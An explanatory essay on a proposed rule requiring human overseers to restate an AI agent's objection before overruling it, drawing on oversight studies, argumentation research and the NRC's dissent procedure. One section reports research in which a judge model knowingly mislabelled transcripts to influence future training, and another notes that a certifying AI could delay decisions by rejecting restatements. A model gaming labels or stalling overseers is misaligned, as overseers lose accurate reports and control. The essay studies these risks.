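# Requiring an overseer to restate an AI's objection before overruling it

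## What is the rule, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Human oversight of AI means that a person monitors an AI system and steps in when it goes wrong. Sometimes the system objects that the person's instruction is a mistake. Under the proposed restatement rule, the person may still overrule the objection, but must first state it fairly in their own words.

The rule combines existing ways of handling disagreement between people. Some government agencies give their staff a formal way to dissent and are obliged to answer them, and some groups appoint a member to argue against a plan before they adopt it. The rule itself is not an established practice, so evidence on whether it would improve decisions about AI is mostly indirect.

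### An untested backup

An engineer asks an AI agent, a language model that can run commands as well as write text, to move her company's customer database to a new system on a Friday evening. The migration rewrites the tables as it runs, so a failure partway through can damage the records. The agent prepares the commands but stops before running them. It reports that last night's backup finished, but that nobody has ever restored a database from one of these backups, so the records may be impossible to recover if the migration fails. It recommends a trial restore first, which would take two hours, but the engineer wants to finish before the weekend.

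Without the rule, she clicks "proceed anyway". The log then contains only a warning and a click, so nobody can tell from it whether she weighed the risk, skimmed the message or misread it. Suppose she mistakenly thought the agent was warning her that there was no backup. She finds last night's file and goes ahead, believing she has dealt with the objection, but the agent's actual objection is still unanswered.

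With the rule, she has to write the objection down before the migration can run. She first writes, "The agent thinks we have no backup", and the mistake comes to light while there is still time to correct it. She then writes, "We have a backup, but nobody has restored from it, so if this breaks the tables we may not get the data back." The rule now allows her either to proceed or to hold off. She might proceed for a good reason, for instance that the hosting company copied the whole disk that afternoon, which the agent couldn't see. Or reading her own sentence might persuade her to run the trial restore.

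Something close to this happened in February 2026. Alexey Grigorev, who runs free online courses in data engineering, wanted to add a new website to the cloud set-up that already hosted his course platform. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, advised him to keep the two separate. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, his account of the incident, says he overruled the advice to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The agent later ran a command that deleted everything in the shared set-up, including a database with two and a half years of students' work, along with the automatic backups. Amazon, which hosted the platform, found a surviving copy and restored it a day later. In an interview with Rootly, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev said "I didn't listen" and counted overruling the agent among his mistakes.

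The parallel is only partial. The advice that Grigorev rejected was about separating two projects, though he also admitted that he had never fully tested a restore. The agent itself proposed the deletion command, without raising any objection, and he let it run. The rule applies only when an AI objects, so it would not have applied to that step.

Whether agents object when they should is a separate problem, and developers give their models guidance on it. But the engineer's agent is behaving as current tests require. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents refrain from acting when they should, includes instructions to take irreversible steps with serious real-world consequences. An agent passes if it refuses or flags the dangerous part, and fails if it carries out the step without question.

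### The terms, and who has the last word

The overseer is the person with authority to accept or reject an AI system's proposals and objections. An objection is the system's stated reason why an instruction or decision is mistaken or should not go ahead. A refusal without a reason does not count, because it gives the overseer nothing to restate. To overrule an objection is to go ahead despite it.

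A faithful restatement makes the objection neither weaker nor stronger. For example, "The agent is nervous about the backup" is too weak because it drops the reason, and "The backup is broken and we will lose everything" is too strong. The rule does not require a steelman, which is the strongest version of an argument and may be better than the one the objector made. A certifier, who could be the objecting AI, another person or another model, has to judge whether the restatement is faithful. How the certifier should test this is a hard question.

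The overseer always remains free to overrule. The rule adds a step and gives the AI no veto. Any version for use in Europe would need this feature anyway. The EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output, in the words of its Article 14, which *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) reprints. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) makes the point that the article asks for more than a human presence: the human has to be able to override. (Legislators have postponed these duties, for the first group of high-risk systems, to December 2027.)

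The rule therefore needs two limits. The overseer must always be able to complete the restatement, because a certifier free to keep rejecting attempts would effectively hold a veto. The rule also should not apply to an emergency stop. Article 14 also requires that overseers can halt the system, and having to restate the objection first would delay the halt.

Some researchers would give machines more authority than this rule does. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) considers when an autonomous agent should override its human teammates' instructions, and sets out the reasoning steps it would need to do so safely. An agent built this way might decline to run the migration at all, whereas under the restatement rule it runs the migration once the engineer has written a sentence restating its objection.

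### Oversight that exists on paper

An overseer can reject an AI's objection without understanding it, and the decision will look the same in the records as a considered one. The rule is meant to address this problem, which is one way that human review can be a formality.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep up the appearance of control while the reviewer lacks the time, expertise, evidence or authority to exercise it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) does not count someone as an overseer if they have to click "approve" for every decision and do so without judgment.

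*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog, gives several examples from public administration. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax data against welfare claims, staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but their targets rewarded volume and many passed the notices on without a proper check.

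According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the programming agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests are harmless, so the rate alone proves little. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced one routine request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers caught it. The figure was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. Anthropic published these numbers to support replacing the human check with an automatic one, and the testers were not working on their own code, where they might have taken more care. Even so, the decline over a session is what one would expect if approving had become a habit.

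All of this evidence is about people who accept what a machine proposes. The engineer with the untested backup overrules the machine instead, and nobody has run the equivalent experiment on overruled objections. The case for the rule depends on the assumption that people can come to click "proceed anyway" as automatically as they click "approve". That seems likely, particularly if objections are frequent and mostly trivial. If objections are rare, there is some hope that people will read them. In Anthropic's figures, users reject 39% of proposals when the agent presents a whole plan rather than a single command, which suggests that they read some of what an agent shows them.

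In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues name four conditions for effective oversight, building on Sterz and colleagues' *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). Overseers need access to the relevant facts, the power to change the outcome, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The restatement rule bears on only part of the first condition. In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), Gaube, Langer and colleagues distinguish between whether information is available to the overseer, whether the overseer notices it, and whether the overseer interprets it correctly. Showing the objection on the screen makes it available, and requiring the engineer to restate it in a box makes it hard to miss. Her restatement also gives some evidence of how she interpreted the objection, which a click cannot do.

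Restating the objection doesn't address the other conditions. Understanding the case better would not have helped a Polish adviser whose manager had forbidden changes. An engineer who will lose her bonus if the migration slips to Monday can restate the objection perfectly and still overrule it for the wrong reason.

### Two ways to be wrong

An overseer can mistakenly overrule an objection that was right (wrongful overruling) or give way to one that was wrong (wrongful yielding). If the backup is sound, or the disk copy makes it irrelevant, wrongful yielding results in two hours of unnecessary testing and a missed deadline.

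The objection was right if the trial restore was worth two hours given what anyone could have known that evening, whether or not disaster followed. The migration may well succeed on Friday even if the backup is useless, but the engineer will have been lucky. An organisation that counts only its disasters will therefore miss most of its wrongful overrulings.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments, on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting faked videos. Their results give an idea of how common each of the two errors is when people and AI systems disagree. The person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. In those cases, people adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own 80% of the time when the AI was wrong. Scaled to a thousand cases, those rates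 give roughly these counts.

| | AI right (210 disagreements) | AI wrong (130 disagreements) |
|---|---|---|
| Person keeps own answer | 139 (wrongful overruling) | 104 |
| Person gives way | 71 | 26 (wrongful yielding) |

Making overruling rarer would not necessarily reduce errors, even though people in these studies wrongly overruled the AI about five times as often as they wrongly deferred to it. Suppose a new procedure cut the number of overrulings from 243 to 143. Total errors would fall from 165 to 65 if all 100 of the prevented overrulings would have been mistaken, but rise to 265 if all 100 would have been correct.

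Signal detection theory, which Berger and colleagues apply to these data, separates the two effects. Let H be the rate at which people follow correct advice and F the rate at which they follow incorrect advice, and let z convert a rate into a position on the normal curve. Then d′ = z(H) − z(F) measures how well people tell good advice from bad, and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)] measures their general reluctance to take advice. With H at 0.34 and F at 0.20, d′ is about 0.43 and c is about 0.63. A d′ of zero would mean people could not tell good advice from bad, so 0.43 is poor. The positive c means they lean towards their own view whatever the quality of the advice.

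A restatement rule is worth having for its own sake only if it raises d′, the engineer's ability to tell sound objections from unsound ones. The risk is that it only lowers c, her threshold for yielding. The rule adds work only when she overrules, because she then has to write a sentence and perhaps make a second attempt. It would probably reduce overrulings even if nobody understood anything better.

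Lowering c can still improve overall accuracy. Berger and colleagues tested a scheme in which a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. Correct AI answers then prevailed in 71% of disagreements instead of 34%, but wrong ones were rejected in only 47% instead of 80%. Accuracy rose overall because the AI was right far more often than it was wrong. With a less reliable AI, the same shift would reduce accuracy.

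These numbers apply only loosely to objections, because the AI systems in the datasets mostly supplied a label or a probability, the tasks had a known answer, and the people had no private knowledge comparable to the engineer's disk copy. But the lesson about measurement still applies. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high rate of human corrections does not by itself indicate good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases alongside the rates. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing it, and recommends planting faults to see how many the reviewer catches. An organisation could likewise plant sound and unsound objections, then count how often the overseer overrules the sound ones and accepts the unsound ones.

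### Reasons, explanations and debates

The rule resembles some better-known practices, the simplest of which is asking the overseer for reasons. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that human review turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. One of the known remedies it lists is documenting a reason for agreeing with the machine as well as for disagreeing. The engineer could do this in ten seconds by writing "Backup completed last night, maintenance window closes at midnight." Both statements are true, but neither shows that she knows what the objection was. An organisation might want both reasons and restatements, but a reason cannot replace a restatement because it describes the overseer's position rather than the objector's.

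Reading an AI's explanation is similar in subject to restating its objection, but it demands less of the overseer. The engineer already has an explanation, because the agent told her why it stopped. Explanations have a disappointing record as a check on bad advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises research in which they sometimes made people more willing to accept wrong recommendations. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. Berger and colleagues found no clear overall improvement in people's ability to tell good advice from bad when the AI explained itself. A reader can finish a fluent paragraph feeling that they understand it, even if they don't. Restating the point without copying it is a harder test, though passing it still does not show that the overseer weighed the point fairly.

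AI safety researchers have proposed a method called debate for questions too difficult for a person to check directly. Two AI systems argue opposite sides, and a person judges which one wins. The engineer, unlike that judge, is a party to the dispute. She already has a plan, a deadline and a view, and only one AI is arguing with her. A debate might also raise a consideration that neither she nor the agent had thought of, whereas the restatement rule adds no new arguments and only requires her to restate the agent's objection.

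## What counts as a fair restatement, and who decides?

In Harvard Business Review's *Barriers and Gateways to Communication* (1952), written with F.J. Roethlisberger, the psychologist Carl Rogers suggested an experiment for ordinary arguments in which each person may speak only after restating the previous speaker's ideas and feelings "accurately and to that speaker's satisfaction". The game theorist Anatol Rapoport took up the idea around 1960 as a way for Cold War opponents to debate. In *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), the philosopher Daniel Dennett made it the first of what he called Rapoport's rules. In the version that The Marginalian (2014) quotes, a critic should put the other side's position so "clearly, vividly, and fairly" that its holder says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way". Dennett explains in an endnote on *Rapoport's Rules* that the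 wording is his own, from memory of a correspondence with Rapoport, now apparently lost.

The rule is easier to recommend than to follow. In *Remarks on Anatol Rapoport's Paper* (1961), a critic whose own paper Rapoport had commented on agreed with his principles but complained of a "wide discrepancy" between them and those comments.

Rogers asks for an accurate restatement, while Dennett asks for one that the other side would prefer to its own wording. Neither instruction is exact enough for an engineer with a deadline. A less demanding option than either is to have her repeat what the agent told her.

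### Repeating, restating and improving

Suppose the engineer only has to copy out the agent's warning about the untested backup. A computer can check the copy letter by letter, so there is nothing to argue about. Pilots read clearances back to air traffic controllers in much the same way, which works because the altitude and heading only have to be received correctly. But the engineer can copy the warning perfectly into the log and still go ahead without understanding it, because she believes that any backup that finished must work.

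A faithful restatement, such as the engineer's second attempt, expresses the same content in different words. In *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* (*Argumentation*, 2026), Younis defines a faithful representation as one that attributes to speakers the commitments they have actually made. Younis also repeats the philosopher Trudy Govier's advice not to miss nuances such as irony and "qualifying phrases". The engineer wrote that "we may not get the data back", and "may" is the qualifying word. If she had written "will", the agent would have sounded alarmist and its objection would have been easier to dismiss.

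This standard is harder to apply because people can misrepresent an objection without writing anything false. In *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), the philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey describe a tactic they call the "weak man", which is defeating the weakest of an opponent's real arguments and treating the whole case as beaten. If the agent had also remarked that the migration script has no comments, an overseer could write "The agent says the script has no comments", which would be accurate but leave out the reason that matters. A faithful restatement therefore has to include the main reason for the objection, and someone has to judge which reason that is.

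The most demanding standard is the steelman, the strongest version of the argument. The engineer might write, "The migration rewrites the tables as it runs, the one person who knows the old system is away until Monday, and an untested backup is as good as none, so we should wait for him." That is a better case for caution than the agent made, but the agent never mentioned the absent colleague, and it asked for a two-hour test, not a delay until Monday. If she phones the colleague and he agrees to stand by, she may think she has dealt with the objection even though the backup is still untested. The steelman can also make her too cautious. If the hosting company's disk copy has already made the backup irrelevant, she may convince herself to wait until Monday because of an objection that was wrong.

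Aikin and Casey call this kind of improvement an "iron man" and argue that it distorts an argument just as a straw man does. In one of their examples, the journalist Lesley Stahl asked the Republican politician Eric Cantor about Ronald Reagan's tax increases in a television interview. Cantor falsely denied that Reagan had ever raised taxes. A blogger then defended Cantor with a different, more defensible claim, that taxes were lower overall by the later years of Reagan's presidency, and accused Stahl of dishonesty. By improving what Cantor had said, the blogger made an accurate question look ill-informed. An improved objection in a log could make an overseer look ill-informed in the same way, because a reviewer reading it months later would think the overseer had overruled a much better argument than the one she received.

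Aikin and Casey accept that the strongest opponent is the most useful one for getting at the truth, and that a teacher who tidies up a student's half-formed point can help the student. They object to improving an argument when the improved version is unlikely to be relevant or to succeed, when working it out takes time needed for more important matters, and when doing so encourages people to keep offering bad arguments. The last two conditions apply to an overseer who receives many objections a day. If she repairs each vague objection before answering it, the agent's developers will also never learn that its objections are vague.

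People often confuse Dennett's rule with steelmanning. Younis points out that the rule requires only a fair and clear statement of the argument, not a stronger version of it. But Dennett's phrasing invites the confusion, because people may well wish they had thought of an argument that their critic has just supplied.

The restatement rule should require the faithful version, because the purpose is to find out whether the engineer has understood this particular warning. The steelman instead helps her work out whether the migration is a good idea. She can write one as well if she has time, provided the log labels it as her own argument and not the agent's.

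### Passing for someone on the other side

One way to test whether people understand a view they reject is to see whether they can pass for someone who holds it. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed this in 2011 and called it the "ideological Turing test", after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human. A vegan, for example, would give reasons for eating meat, and would pass if meat-eaters accepted those reasons as readily as they accept each other's.

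Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, turned the idea into an experiment on three British controversies: veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. They recruited 600 people, a hundred from each side of each topic. Each wrote three reasons that someone on their own side might give and three that someone on the other side might. A separate group of 1,200 people then rated the arguments on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", without knowing which side had written them. Ten people from each side rated each argument.

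The researchers used two tests. An argument passed the absolute test if people who held the view agreed or strongly agreed with it. It passed the relative test if they rated it at least as highly as the average argument from their own side, rounded to the nearest point on the scale.

| Writer's own position | Passed absolute test | Passed relative test |
|---|---|---|
| Vegan | 32% | 71% |
| Not vegan | 71% | 71% |
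| For Covid-19 vaccines | 49% | 54% |
| Against Covid-19 vaccines | 54% | 54% |
| For leaving the EU | 46% | 64% |
| For remaining in the EU | 44% | 66% |

On the relative test, people could state their opponents' reasons convincingly more than half the time, in a session of about ten minutes, but between 29% and 46% of the arguments fell short. Brand and colleagues call the results encouraging, though they say one could read the figures either way.

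The vegans' two scores show how much the pass mark matters. Vegans seem to do badly on the absolute test, but non-vegans rated the vegans' imitations almost as highly as reasons that other non-vegans had written, with averages of 4.46 and 4.49 out of 7. The low score reflected the raters' lack of enthusiasm for the arguments and had little to do with how well the vegans understood them.

Under the restatement rule, the certifier should be asked whether the restatement matches what the agent wrote. Raters in the experiment instead reported whether they agreed with an argument. An agent asked that question about "Backups sometimes fail" would presumably agree, even though the sentence leaves out that nobody has tested this backup. It might also disagree with an accurate summary of an objection it had since reconsidered.

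In one respect, the engineer's task is also easier than the participants', because she has the objection in front of her and they had to imagine what a stranger might say. But the researchers helped the participants by putting the arguments into the first person, changing "they might be scared of needles" to "I am scared of needles", and by removing sarcastic or insulting remarks. An overseer's restatement would reach the certifier unedited, including any sarcasm.

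Brand and colleagues found that people who passed the test thought better of their opponents. On veganism, 70% of those who passed the absolute test rejected the idea that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44% of those who failed. The gap nearly disappeared on the relative test, where the figures were 58% and 56%. On Brexit, 41% of those who passed and 38% of those who failed rejected the idea that their opponents were ignorant. The vaccine study had no such questions. Participants gave these opinions before they wrote any arguments, so writing them cannot have caused the difference. More likely, people who already respect the other side find its reasons easier to state, or some third trait explains both.

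Reading opposing reasons may be enough to improve opinions of the people who hold them. *Exposure to Opposing Reasons Reduces Negative Impressions of Ideological Opponents*, the source of Brand and colleagues' attitude questions, found that people who saw arguments for the opposing position formed a better impression of those who held it. The engineer has already read the agent's reason before she starts to restate it, so any such benefit would not depend on the rule.

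More surprisingly, participants who said they often researched the topic, or often discussed it with people who disagreed, were no more likely to pass. On the absolute test for veganism, they were less likely to pass. An organisation should therefore not assume that its most experienced engineers can skip the restatement.

### What happens when the restatement is wrong

Younis ran three preregistered experiments, each with 200 participants, on how a restatement affects the people who read it. Participants read six short dialogues about which of two charities should receive a donation. Speaker A gave two arguments for one charity, and speaker B replied with an argument for the other. B's argument was always the same, but before making it, B either restated A's position accurately, misrepresented it in about the same number of words, or did not mention it. Each participant saw all three kinds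 of reply, in different dialogues.

In the first experiment, participants rated B's trustworthiness on a seven-point scale. B scored 0.39 points lower after misrepresenting A than after restating A's view accurately, and 0.35 points lower than after not restating it at all. In the second, participants rated how reasonable B's reply was, and the gaps were larger, at 0.74 and 0.67 points. The third measured persuasion by asking participants whether they agreed with the speakers and which charity they would choose. Neither measure differed significantly between the three kinds of reply.

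Younis had predicted that restating an opponent accurately would earn a speaker extra trust, but accurate restatement did no better than no restatement. The two differed by 0.04 points on trust and 0.07 on reasonableness, and neither difference was statistically significant. Younis suggests this may be because B restated A's arguments without refuting them. In earlier research, speakers gained credibility when they mentioned an opposing argument and answered it, but not when they only mentioned it.

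These results support checking restatements for accuracy. If other staff read the log, a distorted summary may make the overseer look worse than overruling the AI with a click and no summary. The experiments give no reason to expect that an accurate summary will earn her more trust. They also could not test whether restating the argument helped B understand A better, because B was a fictional character.

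The participants were onlookers, but Rapoport and Dennett were mainly interested in the effect on the opponent, who should become easier to persuade after feeling understood. A preregistered experiment by Li Li Hwangpo and colleagues, which Silicon Canals reported in August 2026, comes closer to testing that effect. It compared two ways of introducing a counter-argument: assuring the other person that they surely want what is best, or naming the reasons they probably hold and calling those reasons valid. Naming the reasons did about twice as much to improve how the exchange felt. Neither introduction changed opinions more than the counter-argument did on its own.

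Rogers and Rapoport cared about this goodwill because they wanted people in conflict to start listening to each other. An engineer has much less need for an AI agent's goodwill. She is made to restate the agent's warning to check that she understands it, so whether the agent is satisfied matters less than whether somebody competent has compared her restatement with the original.

### The objecting AI as certifier

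Rogers's version makes the objector the judge of whether a restatement is fair. This helps between people because speakers know what they meant and may have left part of it unsaid. The US nuclear regulator has each dissenting employee agree to a summary of their concerns for a similar reason. The advantage is smaller with an AI's objection because the rule covers only the reason the agent has stated, which anyone with access to the log can read.

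Giving the agent this role also gives it a way to delay. It could find fault with one draft after another, or reject a draft for leaving out a reason it had not originally given. On a Friday evening, an hour of this might be enough to stop the migration. The agent could cause such a delay unintentionally by setting a high standard for summaries of its own argument, since even well-made summaries do not always get high marks. Before the main experiments, Younis asked 81 people to rate how accurately speaker B had represented speaker A. The versions written to be accurate averaged 4.88 out of 7, not far above the midpoint of 4. A certifier that insisted on "very accurate" would have rejected many of them.

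Some evidence also suggests that people are poor judges of whether others have understood them. *Disagreement Gets Mistaken for Bad Listening* reports 11 studies with 3,396 adults, in which speakers judged how well someone had listened to them. The researchers held the listener's behaviour constant, or varied it separately, and revealed only after the conversation whether the listener agreed. Speakers consistently rated listeners who disagreed with them as worse listeners. We don't know whether language models make the same mistake, but an agent that receives a restatement under this rule can guess that the overseer is about to overrule it, and the human speakers went wrong when they knew the listener disagreed.

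### Another model as certifier

A separate model has no objection of its own to defend, and it can answer in seconds at any time of day. It may still care about the consequences of its answer.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) studied this problem on a different task in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, published on Anthropic's alignment blog. They gave models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked them to judge whether Sonnet had followed its operator's instructions. In some transcripts Sonnet had refused to help with experiments meant to distress AI systems, and in others it had refused to maintain a system for monitoring citizens. Because Sonnet had not followed the instructions in any of them, the correct label was always "non-compliant".

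The researchers then varied what they told the judge about how its label would be used, while keeping the transcripts and the correct answer the same. In the standard version, transcripts labelled non-compliant would become negative training examples, which would discourage future models from refusing in this way. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 attempts. The error rate fell to 16.7% when transcripts labelled compliant would become the negative examples instead, and it was 27.8% when no consequence was stated. In one case the model wrote in its reasoning that "a literal answer would be NON-COMPLIANT", considered what that label would teach future models, and answered "compliant".

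A stricter definition of the labels counted a model as non-compliant if it refused, delayed or questioned an instruction, even for ethical reasons. This reduced Mythos Preview's error rate in the standard version to 6.7%, but in another 75.6% of attempts the model gave no valid label, mostly because it declined to judge. About 18% of its attempts were therefore correct. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better, with 92.2% correct under the same definition.

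The researchers also added an explicit option to decline, this time with the original, looser definition. The Claude models mostly declined, and none gave the correct label. Some still gave the wrong label, at rates ranging from 4.4% of attempts for Mythos Preview to 26.7% for Sonnet 4.6.

The choice of transcripts limits how far these figures apply. Lynch and colleagues selected refusals that Claude models tend to regard as morally important, and did not search as hard for subjects that would tempt other companies' models. GPT-5.5 mislabelled 11.1% of attempts in the standard version and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.1%, but the researchers warn against concluding that those models are more reliable judges in general. The more robust finding is that the same model judged the same transcript differently when the stated consequence changed.

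A certifier in the database case would face a similar temptation, because calling the engineer's restatement unfaithful would delay a migration that it may consider reckless. The bias might be slight, since few models are likely to object as strongly to a customer database migration as to the surveillance of citizens, but nobody has measured it for restatements.

Not telling the certifier what depends on its verdict should help, but it is unlikely to be enough, because a model can often guess the consequence. Mythos Preview also made errors in more than a quarter of attempts even when no consequence was stated. Asking narrow questions should help too, as the strict definition did in the experiment. An organisation could also test its certifier by submitting the same restatement twice, once with a note that acceptance will let the action proceed and once with a note that it will block the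 action. If the verdict changes, the certifier is judging the action rather than the restatement.

### A colleague as certifier

Ordinary people can tell a fair summary from a distorted one, at least in short exchanges. In Younis's preliminary test, raters with no special training gave the distorted versions an average of 2.54 out of 7 for accuracy and the faithful ones 4.88. A colleague can also be held accountable for the decision afterwards, which a model cannot.

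The drawbacks are mostly practical. A colleague has to be available on a Friday evening and know enough about databases to see that having a backup doesn't mean the backup works. The colleague may also want the migration finished before the weekend. And if requests arrive several times a day, the colleague will probably start approving them without much thought, which would recreate the original problem with a different person.

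For routine objections, asking a separate model narrow questions about the restatement seems the best of the three options. A human certifier makes more sense where a mistake would do serious harm but a short delay would not. The objecting agent can still help without being the judge, by answering the engineer's questions about what it meant.

### If an AI drafts the restatement

An engineer who finds the requirement tedious may ask a chatbot to restate the objection for her. The restatement would probably be fluent and accurate, and the certifier would probably accept it, even though the engineer had only clicked a button. The log would then be more misleading than it was without the rule, because a well-written paragraph under her name suggests that she understood the risk, while a bare "proceed anyway" does not.

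Some kinds of help weaken the check less. An engineer who writes slowly, or is working in her second language, could dictate a rough version and have a model correct the grammar, as long as the log keeps what she originally said. The system could also show her three restatements, one faithful, one too weak and one too strong, and have her pick the faithful one. This takes a few seconds and still requires her to notice the difference. It is a weaker check than writing a restatement, because recognising a good summary is easier than producing one and she has a one in three chance of guessing correctly.

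An organisation can't completely prevent its staff from pasting in text from another program. It can make this less tempting by asking for only one or two sentences and accepting clumsy ones, such as "Backup never tested, might lose everything if this fails."

### A procedure with a time limit

These considerations suggest a procedure along the following lines. Nobody has tested it, and the numbers in it are guesses.

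1. The agent states its objection: what could go wrong, why it thinks so, and what it recommends. The system then locks that text, so that the agent can't add reasons later and fault the engineer for omitting them. If the agent discovers a new danger, it can report it, but this does not restart the clock.
2. The engineer has ten minutes. She can ask the agent what it meant, and then writes one or two sentences of her own on what could go wrong and why.
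3. A separate model receives the objection and the restatement, and nothing else. It answers three questions. Does the restatement describe the same danger? Does it give the main reason? Does it express about the same degree of certainty? Its instructions say that a restatement can be faithful even if the decision that follows is a bad one.
4. If the answer to any question is no, the model has to quote the words that the engineer missed, added or changed. She can then revise her restatement once.
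5. If the model accepts the restatement, the log records it as certified. If the model rejects the second version, declines to answer, or has not answered when the ten minutes are up, the log records the restatement as uncertified and keeps both texts. The engineer must have made at least one attempt, but she does not need the model's approval.
6. She decides whether to proceed or hold off, and adds a line giving her reason.
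7. Within a week, a colleague reads all the uncertified restatements and a sample of the certified ones, looking for mistakes by the certifier as well as by the engineer.

In the database case, the engineer first writes, "The agent thinks we have no backup." This fails on the first question, and the model quotes the agent's statement that last night's backup finished. She rereads the warning and writes her second version, which the model accepts. The exchange might take three minutes.

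The default in step 5 favours the engineer because any other default would give the certifier a veto. But it also lets an engineer in a hurry type nonsense, wait ten minutes and proceed. Her colleague would find the nonsense the following week, too late to protect that database, but could still notice if she did this regularly. The limit would have to be much shorter where a ten-minute wait could do harm, for instance when a fault is already corrupting records and the agent objects to the repair.

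## How do organisations record a dissent before overruling it?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets an employee file a "differing professional opinion" (DPO) against a position the agency has already adopted. Under its 2023 rules, reviewers had to write a short summary of the objection and ask the dissenter to agree to the wording before anyone ruled on it. This is probably the procedure in regular use that most resembles the restatement rule. NASA and the US State Department also run dissent channels, and each handles the objector's words differently.

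### The nuclear regulator's Summary of Issues

The NRC set out the procedure in a directive (NRC, 2023) and revised the programme in March 2026. Employees normally had to try informal discussion first. If that failed, they filled in a form on which they summarised the agency's position, set out their own view and how it differed, described what would happen if the agency did not adopt their view, and said what they proposed instead. They also rated the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity as high, medium or low.

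So the dissenter had to restate the agency's position before the agency restated the dissent. Nobody certified the dissenter's summary, but a manager reading it could see whether the dissenter had misunderstood the position. Meeting the same requirement would take an AI agent almost no effort. If the agent in the database case had to begin by describing the plan, and wrote that the engineer wanted to delete the old system that night, she could correct the misunderstanding instead of overruling the objection.

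A programme manager screened each form and could try to settle the matter informally. If that failed, the agency appointed a panel, normally of three people. A senior manager or adviser, usually from another office, chaired it. Members were not supposed to have authority over the dissenter, and one normally came from a list of names the dissenter could supply.

The panel met the dissenter and wrote a "succinct" Summary of Issues, which it sent to the dissenter for "comment and consensus". The agreed version went to the manager who would decide the case, and later into the panel's report. If the dissenter did not reply within ten business days, the panel could proceed with its own reading of the original form.

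The NRC's instructions for this step covered dissenters who stayed silent, but not those who answered promptly and kept rejecting the wording. That gap probably mattered little at the NRC, because the disputed position was already in force and a dissenter who prolonged the argument only kept it in force longer. An AI agent's objection, however, delays the action, so an organisation that copied the NRC's procedure for AI would need to add a time limit to this step.

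Once the summary was agreed, the panel could review only the issues in it. A new issue normally needed either informal discussion or a fresh filing. An appeal could cover only the same issues.

Earlier experience explains why the agency wanted this. A special review panel at the NRC (2002) read the files of all 47 dissents staff had filed since 1994. It found that cases often ran late, partly because the issues expanded or multiplied during the review. People who had served on panels told the reviewers they sometimes needed the issues clarified at the start, and some wanted a ban on redefining them later. The reviewers recommended an early meeting with the dissenter to settle what the case was about.

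An agreed summary keeps reviewers on the right question, even if it doesn't improve anyone's understanding. So does locking the agent's objection before the engineer restates it. But a dissenter who learns something halfway through may then have to start again, which is dangerous unless the new point is minor. The NRC allowed for this by letting two senior officials approve additions.

The panel had a goal of 75 business days for its report, and the deciding manager then had 30 more. The panel's conclusions did not bind the manager, who had to send the dissenter a memorandum giving the decision and its reasons. The directive encouraged but did not require a meeting with the dissenter before the decision. Employees could appeal to the agency's most senior staff official, or to the commissioners if their office reported to them. The overall goals were 135 business days (a little over six months)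 for a decision and 77 for an appeal. Whatever the outcome, dissenters had to carry out any tasks the decision gave them, just as the agent runs the migration once the engineer has overruled its objection.

Unlike the restatement rule, this procedure had the panel write the summary, and the manager who overruled the dissent only received a copy. An agreed summary written by somebody else makes it harder for a manager to claim not to have known about the objection, but it is no evidence that the manager understood it.

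### A dissent about earthquakes

Michael Peck's dissent over Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the Californian coast, went through every stage of the programme under an earlier version of the rules. Peck had been the NRC's senior resident inspector there. In 2011 the plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, sent the agency new research on nearby earthquake faults. Peck concluded that three of the faults could shake the plant harder than the design earthquake in its licence.

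The NRC compared the new estimates with a separate, more severe analysis that it had accepted decades earlier for another fault, the Hosgri. By that measure, the plant could cope. Peck argued that this was the wrong benchmark, and that the plant should not operate until its owner showed that the plant met the right one or the agency amended the licence.

Peck filed his dissent in July 2013. A panel reviewed it, and in May 2014 the director of the NRC's reactor office ruled against him. Peck appealed, and the agency's top staff official rejected the appeal that September. The plant kept running throughout the fourteen-month process.

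Peck was disputing whether the Hosgri analysis was the right test, so repeating its result would not have answered him. His objection could easily have been misstated as "Peck thinks an earthquake could wreck the plant", which sounds like a fair summary but is a claim the Hosgri analysis does answer. The engineer who reads "untested backup" as "no backup" makes the same kind of mistake by finding a good answer to a similar but different objection.

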